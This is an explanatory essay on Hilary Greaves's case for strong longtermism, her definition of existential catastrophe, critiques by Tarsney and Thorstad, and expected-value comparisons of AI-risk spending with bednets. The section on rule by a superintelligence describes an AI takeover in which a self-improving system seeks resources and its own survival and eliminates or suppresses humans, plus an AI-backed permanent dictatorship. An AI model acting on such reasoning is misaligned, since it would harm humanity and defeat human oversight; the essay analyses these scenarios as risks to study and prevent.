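# Hilary Greaves on existential risk and AI as priorities for the long-term future

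## Greaves's writings, strong longtermism and the meaning of existential catastrophe

Hilary Greaves is a British philosopher at the University of Oxford. She began in the philosophy of physics, writing on quantum mechanics and the symmetries of spacetime, then moved into ethics. From 2017 to 2022 she was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research center on how to do the most good with limited money and time. With her Oxford colleague William MacAskill, she defends strong longtermism, the view that an option's effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Two of the main ways they propose to act on this view are reducing the risk of human extinction and shaping artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

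Greaves sets out her view in four main texts, three of them co-written. The central one is *The case for strong longtermism* by Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They circulated an earlier version in 2019, and the paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a volume by supporters and critics that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) covers much of the same ground more briefly for general readers. "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", which she wrote with Christian Tarsney (working paper 2023, book chapter 2025), is about how far the view extends beyond a few risks from technology. The claims about money and priorities come from this joint work, but Greaves alone wrote *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), which carefully defines what she and her co-authors want to prevent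 and was published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024.

### Her public statements on AI

Outside these papers, Greaves has spoken about AI only occasionally. The philosopher Theron Pummer interviewed her on April 29, 2020, and the summary of Pummer's *Hilary Greaves talks longtermism* (2020) lists artificial superintelligence among the topics, along with poverty, global health and extinction.

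In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), a podcast interview of October 21 that year for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Greaves called extinction a very good example of a lock-in, a change that stays in place for an extremely long time. She said other lock-ins could matter in a similar way. One that she called very salient is that the rest of history might depend on the values built into an AI that takes extreme power "within the next century or two, if there is one". Such values might be much harder to change than a human being's, partly because AIs do not have the same tendency to die. If people today can get better values into such a system, the effect could last. She did not forecast that such an AI would arrive.

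By May 16, 2023, Greaves's home page listed AI among the topics she had recently been thinking about. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Greaves signed the statement, though the list of signatories does not give signing dates.

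The 2023 sentence leaves open how likely extinction is and what anyone should do about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, goes much further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe. Signing the 2023 sentence does not commit anyone to the later statement. No interview, talk or new paper by Greaves devoted to AI has been found from 2025 or 2026, so her existing papers are the source for her stance.

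### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill draw the line between the near and the far future at about 100 years after the decision. Their official thesis concerns the most important decisions that people face today, and it has two clauses:

1. Any option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future.
2. Any option that is nearly the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

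Under the first clause, someone looking for a nearly best option can start by considering only effects more than a century away, because any option that does poorly on those effects is ruled out. The second clause concerns when the benefits of the best options occur. Both clauses are comparative. Greaves and MacAskill think the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small.

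Greaves applied strong longtermism to "a wide class of decision situations" in the 2020 interview, and her piece with Thornley applies it to "many situations". The 2021 paper's version covers only three: a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual deciding the same, and an individual choosing a career. This version would be true even if both clauses failed for every other decision, which makes it less sweeping and much easier to defend than it sounds.

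Nobody knows what any of these options will achieve, so they are compared by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They count future people in the same way. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10^17 people. Multiplying by the 0.1% chance gives an expected 10^14 people, or 100 trillion, even though on these odds that future almost certainly won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill concede that how to treat very small probabilities is controversial, and that their argument may not work under a different approach.

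They need an estimate of the most good that money can do within the century for the near-term side of the comparison. They use antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This is a rough ceiling. They admit that a more speculative project or work on behalf of factory-farmed animals might do more good, and they deliberately leave out any good the nets do in later centuries. They reply that the figure could rise a lot without changing the result, but this is only as convincing as the figures for the long-term side.

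Greaves and MacAskill then have to show that one ratio is large. The ratio is the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future, divided by the largest near-future benefit that any option offers. If the ratio is 100, for example, and the largest near-future benefit is counted as 1, the best option overall is worth at least 100, and an option 90% as good is worth at least 90. At most 1 of that 90 can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. That is nearly all of the option's value, and at least 89% of the best far-future result available without net near-future harm. They prove the general version in an appendix. People disagree with them over whether the ratio is anything like that large, not over the arithmetic.

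So far this is a claim about value, about which options are better. Philosophers who deny that we must always do what is best can accept it and still deny that we have a duty to choose those options. To argue for the duty, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a child whose football has landed in a shallow pond. Wading in to fetch it might do slightly more good than staying dry, but you don't have to do it. If the child is drowning, you must go in. They think this is because rescuing the child has *much* better effects than staying dry and requires comparatively little sacrifice, and that whenever both conditions hold, the better action is a duty. They think longtermist work meets both conditions.

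Taken literally, that principle is too strong, since it makes no exception for actions that violate people's rights. But paying for research on pandemics or AI doesn't violate anyone's rights, so a narrower principle would be enough for the options they have in mind. The argument depends mainly on whether those options are "much better", and so on the same ratio as before.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

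Many of the options that Greaves and MacAskill expect to be best are attempts to prevent an existential catastrophe. People use that phrase in different ways, and Greaves set out to classify its possible meanings.

Greaves argues that the obvious definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, is wrong in two ways. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. Second, humans are special from an impartial point of view because they are highly sentient and highly intelligent, not because of their species. If a successor had those properties too, whether it evolved naturally or was an artificial intelligence that humans made, its replacing us need not be a catastrophe. She adds in a footnote that even if an AI that feels nothing took over and humanity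 died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

On Greaves's account, whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI would do with the world afterwards. Readers who care about humanity in particular, and not only about how much good there is, will find this cold, but Greaves says she is speaking from the impartial standpoint.

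Even after these repairs, the concept of extinction is too narrow. A nuclear war could leave a small population permanently at subsistence level. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, with most people living badly. Extreme climate change could reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner. Greaves wants a concept that includes all of these, so she uses premature extinction as a benchmark and looks for events that are about as bad or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics deny. She leaves open what benchmark people who deny it should use instead.

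One could measure badness by how things actually turn out. But suppose you help somebody across the road, this changes who is born later, and a century on one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship. Your good deed would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" rather than absurd, and she keeps the actual-outcome definition as a respectable alternative. Her preference, though, is to go by expected value. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

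E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the world's whole course, and p stands for the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports at the time. E[V, p] is the expected value of V under p. p_C stands for the same probabilities shifted so that C is certain to happen, and p_X for the probabilities shifted in the same way for X, the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected loss of value from C. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

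Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value is 120 as things stand and would be 20 if humanity vanished today. Humanity's future is then worth 100. An event that lowered the total to 25 would destroy 95% of that value, which is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. An event that lowered it to 50 would destroy 70% and qualify only at the 50% threshold. A future in which an AI runs everything and people live on in tolerable but diminished conditions could easily fall between the two thresholds, so two people who agree about every fact might still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

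Most earlier writers define existential catastrophe in terms of lost "potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Nick Bostrom's older definition is similar. Greaves points out that if potential means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing ever destroys it. Her example is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, yet this is plainly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. The dictatorship changes how probability is spread between good futures and bad ones. Greaves concludes that once potential takes account of that spread, it amounts to expected value, and that using the term "expected value" is less confusing.

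A further question is how to shift the probabilities so that C is certain. Greaves tests this on a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to see the regime fall within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Then the public finds out. Intuitively, the discovery is not an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the public has only now learned of it.

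Conditioning, the usual way of making an event certain, gives the wrong result here. It discards every possible world in which the discovery does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0 (no better than extinction) if it is permanent, and that people had given permanence a 10% chance. Their expected value was 90. Nearly all the worlds in which they find compelling evidence of permanence are worlds in which the regime *is* permanent, so after conditioning the expected value drops to about 0. The loss of around 90 exceeds the threshold of 81 at α = 90%, so the bad news counts as a catastrophe in its own right.

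Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, an operation from the theory of rational choice. One asks what would happen in each possible world if the discovery were made there, holding fixed everything before it. The regime stays permanent in the worlds where it is permanent and fragile in the worlds where it is fragile, although in the fragile worlds the public has been misled. The chance of permanence remains 10% and the expected value remains 90, so the discovery does no harm. She does not claim that this matters much in practice, since the wrong verdict would not obviously lead anyone to spend money badly.

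Whether the takeover itself qualifies as an existential catastrophe depends on how much its description includes, and the inequality does not specify this. If we start from people's probabilities before the takeover, imaging on "a dictatorship takes over that AI has made permanent" removes almost all the expected value. Imaging on just "a dictatorship takes over", with permanence still at 10%, removes only about a tenth of it. Greaves considers avoiding this problem by using objective chances at the level of ordinary descriptions of the world. On that approach, the chance of recovery collapses at the takeover, because the AI technology exists whether or not the public knows of it. But then one has to say whether the right level of description is chemistry, psychology or politics, and she finds that complication worse.

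Her final definition adds one more word, "permanent", because of a deliberately unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world goes back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. Greaves is inclined to exclude such cases because the dangers people actually worry about, such as extinction and AI-backed dictatorship, are bad mainly for their effects on all the centuries that follow.

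## Why averting extinction or AI takeover could have lasting effects

Most of what people do stops mattering fairly soon. Companies fold, later parliaments repeal laws, and many reforms would have come twenty years later anyway. If every action is like that, the enormous size of the future doesn't support strong longtermism, because nobody can do anything for the people who will live in it. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis, which says that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects dominate. In 2019, they regarded it as the most serious objection to their view.

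The hypothesis concerns expected effects. Actual effects almost certainly do last, since even helping somebody across the road changes who is born later. But nobody can tell in advance whether those changes will be good or bad, so in trivial decisions they cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for some choices, such as whether to click your fingers, but reject it for a society deciding how to spend its money. To show this, they need to prove only that at least one available option has lasting expected effects, not that most spending does.

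There are decent reasons to side with the pessimists. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney points out that political and economic forecasters often do little better than chance, that their accuracy falls as they look further ahead, and that hardly anyone in history has foreseen the effects of their own actions centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill need an effect that both lasts and matters. An effect that only lasts is easy to produce. If you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years, but nobody will be better off.

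### The recipe for lasting effects

Greaves and MacAskill offer a recipe for finding such effects:

1. Consider every state the world could be in at a single moment, down to the finest physical detail. The history of the universe is a path through this space of possible states.
2. Look for two or more *persistent states* that differ a lot in value. A persistent state is a region of the space such that, if the world is in it, the expected time for which the world stays there is extremely long.
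3. Check that the world is not yet in any of these regions but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
4. Find something people can do now that makes a better region more likely and a worse one less likely.

An action that passes all four steps has lasting effects by construction. The effects last as long as the world stays in the same region, and it can change a great deal there, so nobody has to predict the politics of the year 50,000.

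In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill used the term "attractor state" for a region where the world, once it enters, *tends* to remain for an extremely long time. The 2021 definition of a "persistent state" refers to the *expected* time instead. A regime with a 99% chance of collapsing within a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years is not an attractor state, because it does not tend to last, but it is a persistent state, because its expected duration is about ten million years. The 2019 version also required that the world be "fairly likely" to settle into one of the regions, while the 2021 version requires only that this be possible. Both changes make the recipe easier to satisfy, but they also let the argument rest on less likely outcomes.

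The new name is better in one respect. In physics, an attractor pulls in whatever comes near it, but extinction can be permanent even if nothing pulls the world toward it.

### Extinction and survival

Extinction is clearly persistent, because humanity is extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. It is harder to show that survival is persistent. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill called survival an attractor state only "to a lesser extent", because of the grave risks people face. By 2021 they called it persistent without that qualification. They reasoned that humanity's expected future is vast.

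Greaves and MacAskill's evidence for this mostly concerns natural risks. They cite an estimate, based on our species' survival for over 200,000 years, that natural causes alone would leave us at least another 87,000 years. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Neither figure covers the dangers people create for themselves, and they acknowledge that technology brings new extinction risks as well as new protection.

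They reply that the average can be large even when early extinction is quite likely, just as a 0.1% chance of a billion-year future was enough to make the expected number of people 100 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but the reply holds only if a civilization able to destroy itself has a real chance of lasting that long.

Extinction also doesn't quite fit step 3 of the recipe, because humanity already exists and so the world is already in one of the two persistent states. This is easy to fix, since making the world less likely to leave a good state can matter as much as steering it into one. But it means that surviving this century doesn't by itself ensure long-term survival, because the same danger can return in the next.

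### Rule by a superintelligence

Greaves and MacAskill also apply the recipe to futures in which an ASI holds power. They describe two routes to such a future.

The first is AI takeover. Once people build a human-level AI, it designs better versions of itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it can pursue them better with more resources and fewer threats to its survival. This gives it a reason to take over the world and eliminate or permanently suppress humans, and it would probably succeed because it is so much more capable than they are.

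The other route is entrenchment, which begins with a human leader. In this scenario, an authoritarian country develops ASI first, with enough of a lead to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before dying, the leader passes control to an ASI successor. The leader could program the successor's goals directly, have it learn them from the leader's speech and behavior, or have it run a digital copy of the leader's brain.

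Dictatorships have usually ended when the dictator died, lost a war or faced a revolt. Greaves and MacAskill think an ASI could avoid all three. It could watch every part of society and copy itself as easily as people copy software today. The code that fixes its goals could survive even as its hardware wore out. Its rule could therefore last as long as civilization does, and its goals would largely determine how good or bad the world was.

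The persistent states in this case are different versions of ASI rule, some much better than others. Technical research and policy work would help by changing which version comes about, but only if done before the system starts acting in the world.

Copying removes death from old age as a reason for regimes to end, but an ASI might still change its goals as it repeatedly redesigned itself, or its copies might come into conflict. Greaves and MacAskill argue the point in a few sentences and cite an unpublished manuscript for the claim that rule by an ASI could last. On the 2021 definition, though, they don't need near-permanence to be likely, because a modest chance of it would make the expected duration very long.

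The recipe rules some things out. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill also applied it to world government and climate change, and were unsure about the latter. The damage would persist if a hotter planet is permanently worse to live on, but most of it would be temporary if warming forces people through a costly, limited period of adaptation.

### Why the argument needs the AI case

If preventing extinction were the only way to help the far future, strong longtermism would depend on the claim that it is very bad if huge numbers of happy people never exist. Many people reject this claim. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out early, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them. It would be terrible for the people it kills, but that harm would occur in the near future.

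Greaves and MacAskill argue that the AI case avoids this dispute, because an ASI in power would probably oversee an enormous population. More resources would help it whether it wanted to build temples, do research or make paperclips, so it would have a reason to settle other star systems and create a large workforce. There would be a great many future beings with or without an AI takeover, so the question is how well their lives go, and nearly everyone agrees that it is better if they go well.

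The case for AI safety work also applies if one is pessimistic about the future. Someone who expects future lives to contain more suffering than happiness on average has no reason to want civilization to last longer, but still has strong reason to want it to be less bad. AI safety work could help with that, even if the resulting future is still worse than no future at all.

One exception is the "narrow" person-affecting view, on which two outcomes that contain different people can't be compared. Since any large change to the future alters who exists, a narrow view can't be used to judge whether a cruel ASI is worse than a kind one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is a good reason to reject narrow views. They also set aside theories on which outcomes with different *numbers* of people can't be compared. "Wide" views match up the members of the two populations and compare their welfare pair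 by pair. These views mostly imply that the AI catastrophes are bad.

A bigger weakness is that the workforce might consist almost entirely of AIs. Greaves and MacAskill think there are reasons to believe such beings would have moral status. If they are wrong, and an ASI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, the result is morally the same as extinction, and the argument again depends on the disputed claim in population ethics. This is less of a problem for the entrenchment scenario, because a human ruler might well want a very large number of human followers. So the argument is independent of population ethics for some AI catastrophes but not others, and its independence is doubtful in the classic scenario where AI kills everybody.

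### Tarsney's model of fading effects

All of this assumes that persistent states last long enough, and Tarsney has tried to work out how long that is. He adds that the alternative has to persist too. If people stop a badly designed AI from taking power in 2040 but a similar one takes power in 2090, their work has delayed the takeover by fifty years. That delay may be well worth having, but it is not a far-future benefit.

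In the model, later events can cancel what people achieve now. If the aim is for an intelligent civilization to exist, a later catastrophe cancels the effect by destroying the civilization that people saved. A replacement cancels it from the other side. If humanity dies out but another intelligent species evolves, or aliens settle this part of the universe, saving humanity makes less difference than it seemed to. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a single annual rate, r. The expected value of a project is then

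p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the project raises the chance that civilization exists in a thousand years, which is when Tarsney's far future begins. v_e is the value that civilization produces on Earth each year, v_s is the value it produces around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars it has reached by time t. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has canceled the project's effect by time t, so r works exactly like a discount rate. Greaves and MacAskill reject discounting future welfare merely because it comes later, and they concede that even a modest discount of that kind would defeat their argument. Tarsney discounts distant benefits because they may never arrive, which doesn't require the moral premise that later welfare matters less.

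He compares $1 million spent on existential risk with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries, which he assumes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately makes most of his other assumptions unfavorable to longtermism. To estimate p, he supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years devoting all its labor to survival, it would raise its chance of surviving by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star.

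On these numbers, the existential risk project is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one canceling event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks it plausible, but far from obvious, that the true rate is lower. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the threshold falls to 0.000000012 a year, or one event in 83 million years. This is very hard to meet, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

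These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth later supports a hundred times as much value as it does today, the Earth-bound threshold loosens to 0.006 a year. Uncertainty also strengthens the case for longtermism. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then no more than one in a million, the project is already worth at least 47 times the public health spending. But nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million case in which both conditions hold, which will bother anyone who dislikes basing decisions on tiny probabilities.

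Tarsney's verdict is mixed but favorable overall. He says people should perhaps be longtermists on the scale of thousands or millions of years, rather than billions. He also suspects that reforms to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, or easier to achieve later if people fail now. That would favor work on existential risk.

### Thorstad's constant-risk argument

David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett, reaches a more damaging result with simpler mathematics in *High risk, low reward*. Let every century of human existence be worth v, let the risk of extinction be r in every century, and let all value stop at extinction. The expected value of the world is then

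v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century goes up by f × r. If humanity does get through, this century and everything after it are together worth v/r on average. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so eliminating *all* of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, however long the future might be.

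Suppose the risk is 20% per century, and a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of survival rises by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries on average, so the project is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 0.1% per century, survival is worth a thousand centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by just one in ten thousand. The project is again worth a tenth of a century, because the lower risk that makes the expected future longer also leaves less risk to remove.

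Thorstad's result is closer to Tarsney's than it looks, and the two differ because of what they assume about how present risk compares with future risk. When humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney's formula comes to roughly p × v/r, and Thorstad's is the same with f × r in place of p. Tarsney chooses p separately from r, the later rate of catastrophe, so present efforts look very valuable if the future is safe. Thorstad ties p to r, which is correct if later centuries are as dangerous as this one.

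Even if life improves over time, reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the risk is already fairly low. Thorstad's figures show this for a case where the value of a century grows with the square of time. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the same proportional cut is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century.

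Greaves and MacAskill have a version of this problem too. Their most cautious estimate of the future has ten billion people living in each of 10,000 centuries. For a future that long, a constant risk would have to be about one in 10,000 per century, yet they put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century alone at no less than one in 1,000. Being unsure about the level of constant risk doesn't help, since the value of removing a given fraction of it is the same at every level, so their argument depends on risk falling.

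### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk think the risk will fall. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in a short dangerous period between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control it. If so, surviving this century could lead to a very long and safe future. Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis, if true, could restore the astronomical value of preventing extinction.

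How much it restores depends on the details. The table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the value of one century. They assume a risk of 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
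| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Getting through a dangerous period has lasting effects only if the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If you face a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. But if that daily risk continues for a year, you will almost certainly die anyway, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but gives few details of how. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. But consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas the dangers that most worry people, AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop an ASI that had conquered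 the Earth.

In a footnote, he sets aside a further argument, that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every other risk. He does so because the argument raises too many questions for a single paper. This is the most important omission for Greaves and MacAskill, because such an entity would closely resemble the ASI ruler they describe.

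AI can end the perils only if ASI arrives within a few centuries; otherwise they last too long. The world ASI runs also has to be extremely safe, with a risk nearer 0.01% than 1% per century, including the risk that the ASI fails or fights its own copies. It has to preserve beings whose lives are worth living, since an ASI that eliminated everyone would make the world stable but worthless. And people have to secure a good outcome permanently. If each new generation of AI brings the same chance of a disastrous takeover, then takeover risk is constant, and Thorstad's arithmetic applies to it as it does to extinction risk.

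The claim that an ASI's rule could be nearly permanent therefore supports both cases. It makes the AI case fit the recipe, and it is also a leading explanation for why the risk of extinction from pandemics or war might one day become very low. Both cases lose much of their support if the claim is false. But if it is true, the safety comes from a ruler that nobody can remove, which is also what makes the entrenchment scenario so frightening. Anyone who would rather not have such a ruler, even a kind one, needs some other reason to think the danger will pass.

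## Whether spending on AI risk beats the best short-term charity

Even if the danger eventually passes and humanity has a long future to lose, money spent on AI risk today still has to do more good than antimalarial bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. To compare the two, Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of lives they expect the future to hold by the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe. Both numbers are rough, and their estimates of the number of future lives differ by a factor of ten billion.

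### How many lives the future might hold

Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplies how long civilization lasts by how many people could live in each century. "Digital life" means conscious AIs, which Greaves and MacAskill count as people if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
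|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar system, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Their main estimate is 10^24 expected lives, which they think is the least that anyone could reasonably believe. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way is enough to produce a number this large. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system and no chance of digital minds or settlement farther out. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is the first row of the table, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

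Scenarios with very large populations dominate the expected number of future people because that number is a probability-weighted average. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by 100. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize with readers who don't want the case to depend on tiny chances of settling the galaxy, so they also run every calculation on the two smaller estimates, of which the restricted estimate is the hardest test.

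### The AI calculation

In 2021, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% over the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together these give

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000, for $1 billion

$1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting the catastrophe. With 10^24 lives at stake, that chance is worth a trillion lives. It is worth a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate.

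Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding nearly all the undetected asteroids of that size would cost up to $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they use a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century and suppose that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce it by a hundredth.

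| Lives saved per $100 | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only spending on AI risk beats bednets in the last column. Pandemic work comes close, at 0.02 lives per $100 against 0.025 for bednets, and the gap means little because Greaves and MacAskill describe the pandemic cost figure as very conservative. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which found most of the large asteroids near the Earth for $71 million, scores 0.05 on the restricted estimate, but that money has already been spent, and it went on the easiest part of the job.

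AI safety does best of the options but has the weakest evidence behind it. Astronomers have good data on how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Their 0.1% figure starts from surveys of experts, but they give no source for the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes.

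The estimate of 100 lives leaves a lot of room for error, since it is 4,000 times the bednet figure. If the other numbers are right, $1 billion would have to avert only one in 400,000 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen to match bednets. Most of that room disappears if the future is short. Under the constant 20% risk per century that Thorstad considers, surviving this century is worth about five centuries of life, or 50 billion lives. The AI figure then falls from 100 to 0.05, only twice the bednet figure.

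### What has changed since 2021

Greaves and MacAskill drew on a 2018 paper in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from human-level AI, but they deliberately used a figure fifty times lower. A 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers and included a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median matches the earlier one, but an expected-value calculation that gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean.

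That survey is now three years old, but researchers still use it as the standard of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median of 10% when asked the survey's question. This adds little, because the models learned from what people write about AI. Individual experts sometimes give estimates above the median. CBS News (2026) reported one from a leading researcher at an AI company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about policy, so it can't replace the 0.1% figure, but it gives little reason to think experts have stopped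 worrying.

These surveys measure opinion, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives one reaction to the 2023 results in its headline and also reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that researchers gave similar answers to four differently worded questions. That consistency shows that the wording didn't produce the 5%, but not that the researchers can forecast extinction accurately.

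If you use a 5% risk of AI catastrophe instead of 0.1%, the restricted estimate for AI rises from 100 lives per $100 to 5,000. The spending can then be defended even without caring about the far future. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people. At a 0.1% risk, $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or one per $12,500, about a third as good as bednets. At 5%, it would save one per $250, sixteen times better than bednets. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a web forum post, makes a similar comparison, counting only people alive now, and estimates $375 per life for AI and $4,500 for bednets. All of this still depends on the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes.

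The funding figure is more out of date. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the only major foundation focused on AI safety spent under $30 million a year on it, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. The field is much larger now, which lowers the result because early donors fund the best projects first and later money does less good.

How far extra spending lowers the estimate depends on how quickly returns diminish. One common assumption is that each doubling of total spending buys the same amount of safety, so a field with ten times the money gets a tenth as much from the next dollar. A tenfold rise in spending would then cut the restricted estimate for AI from 100 to 10 lives per $100, still 400 times the bednet figure. Spending would have to grow 4,000-fold to bring AI level with bednets, reaching about $120 billion a year if you start from that one foundation's budget.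 Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best longtermist projects, which is far more than it spends now.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

If there is so little evidence, the calculation may only reflect what Greaves and MacAskill already believed. They have some sympathy with this objection, and they show what someone would have to believe to favour bednets instead. One example uses the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the assumption that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. AI spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets are 25 times better.

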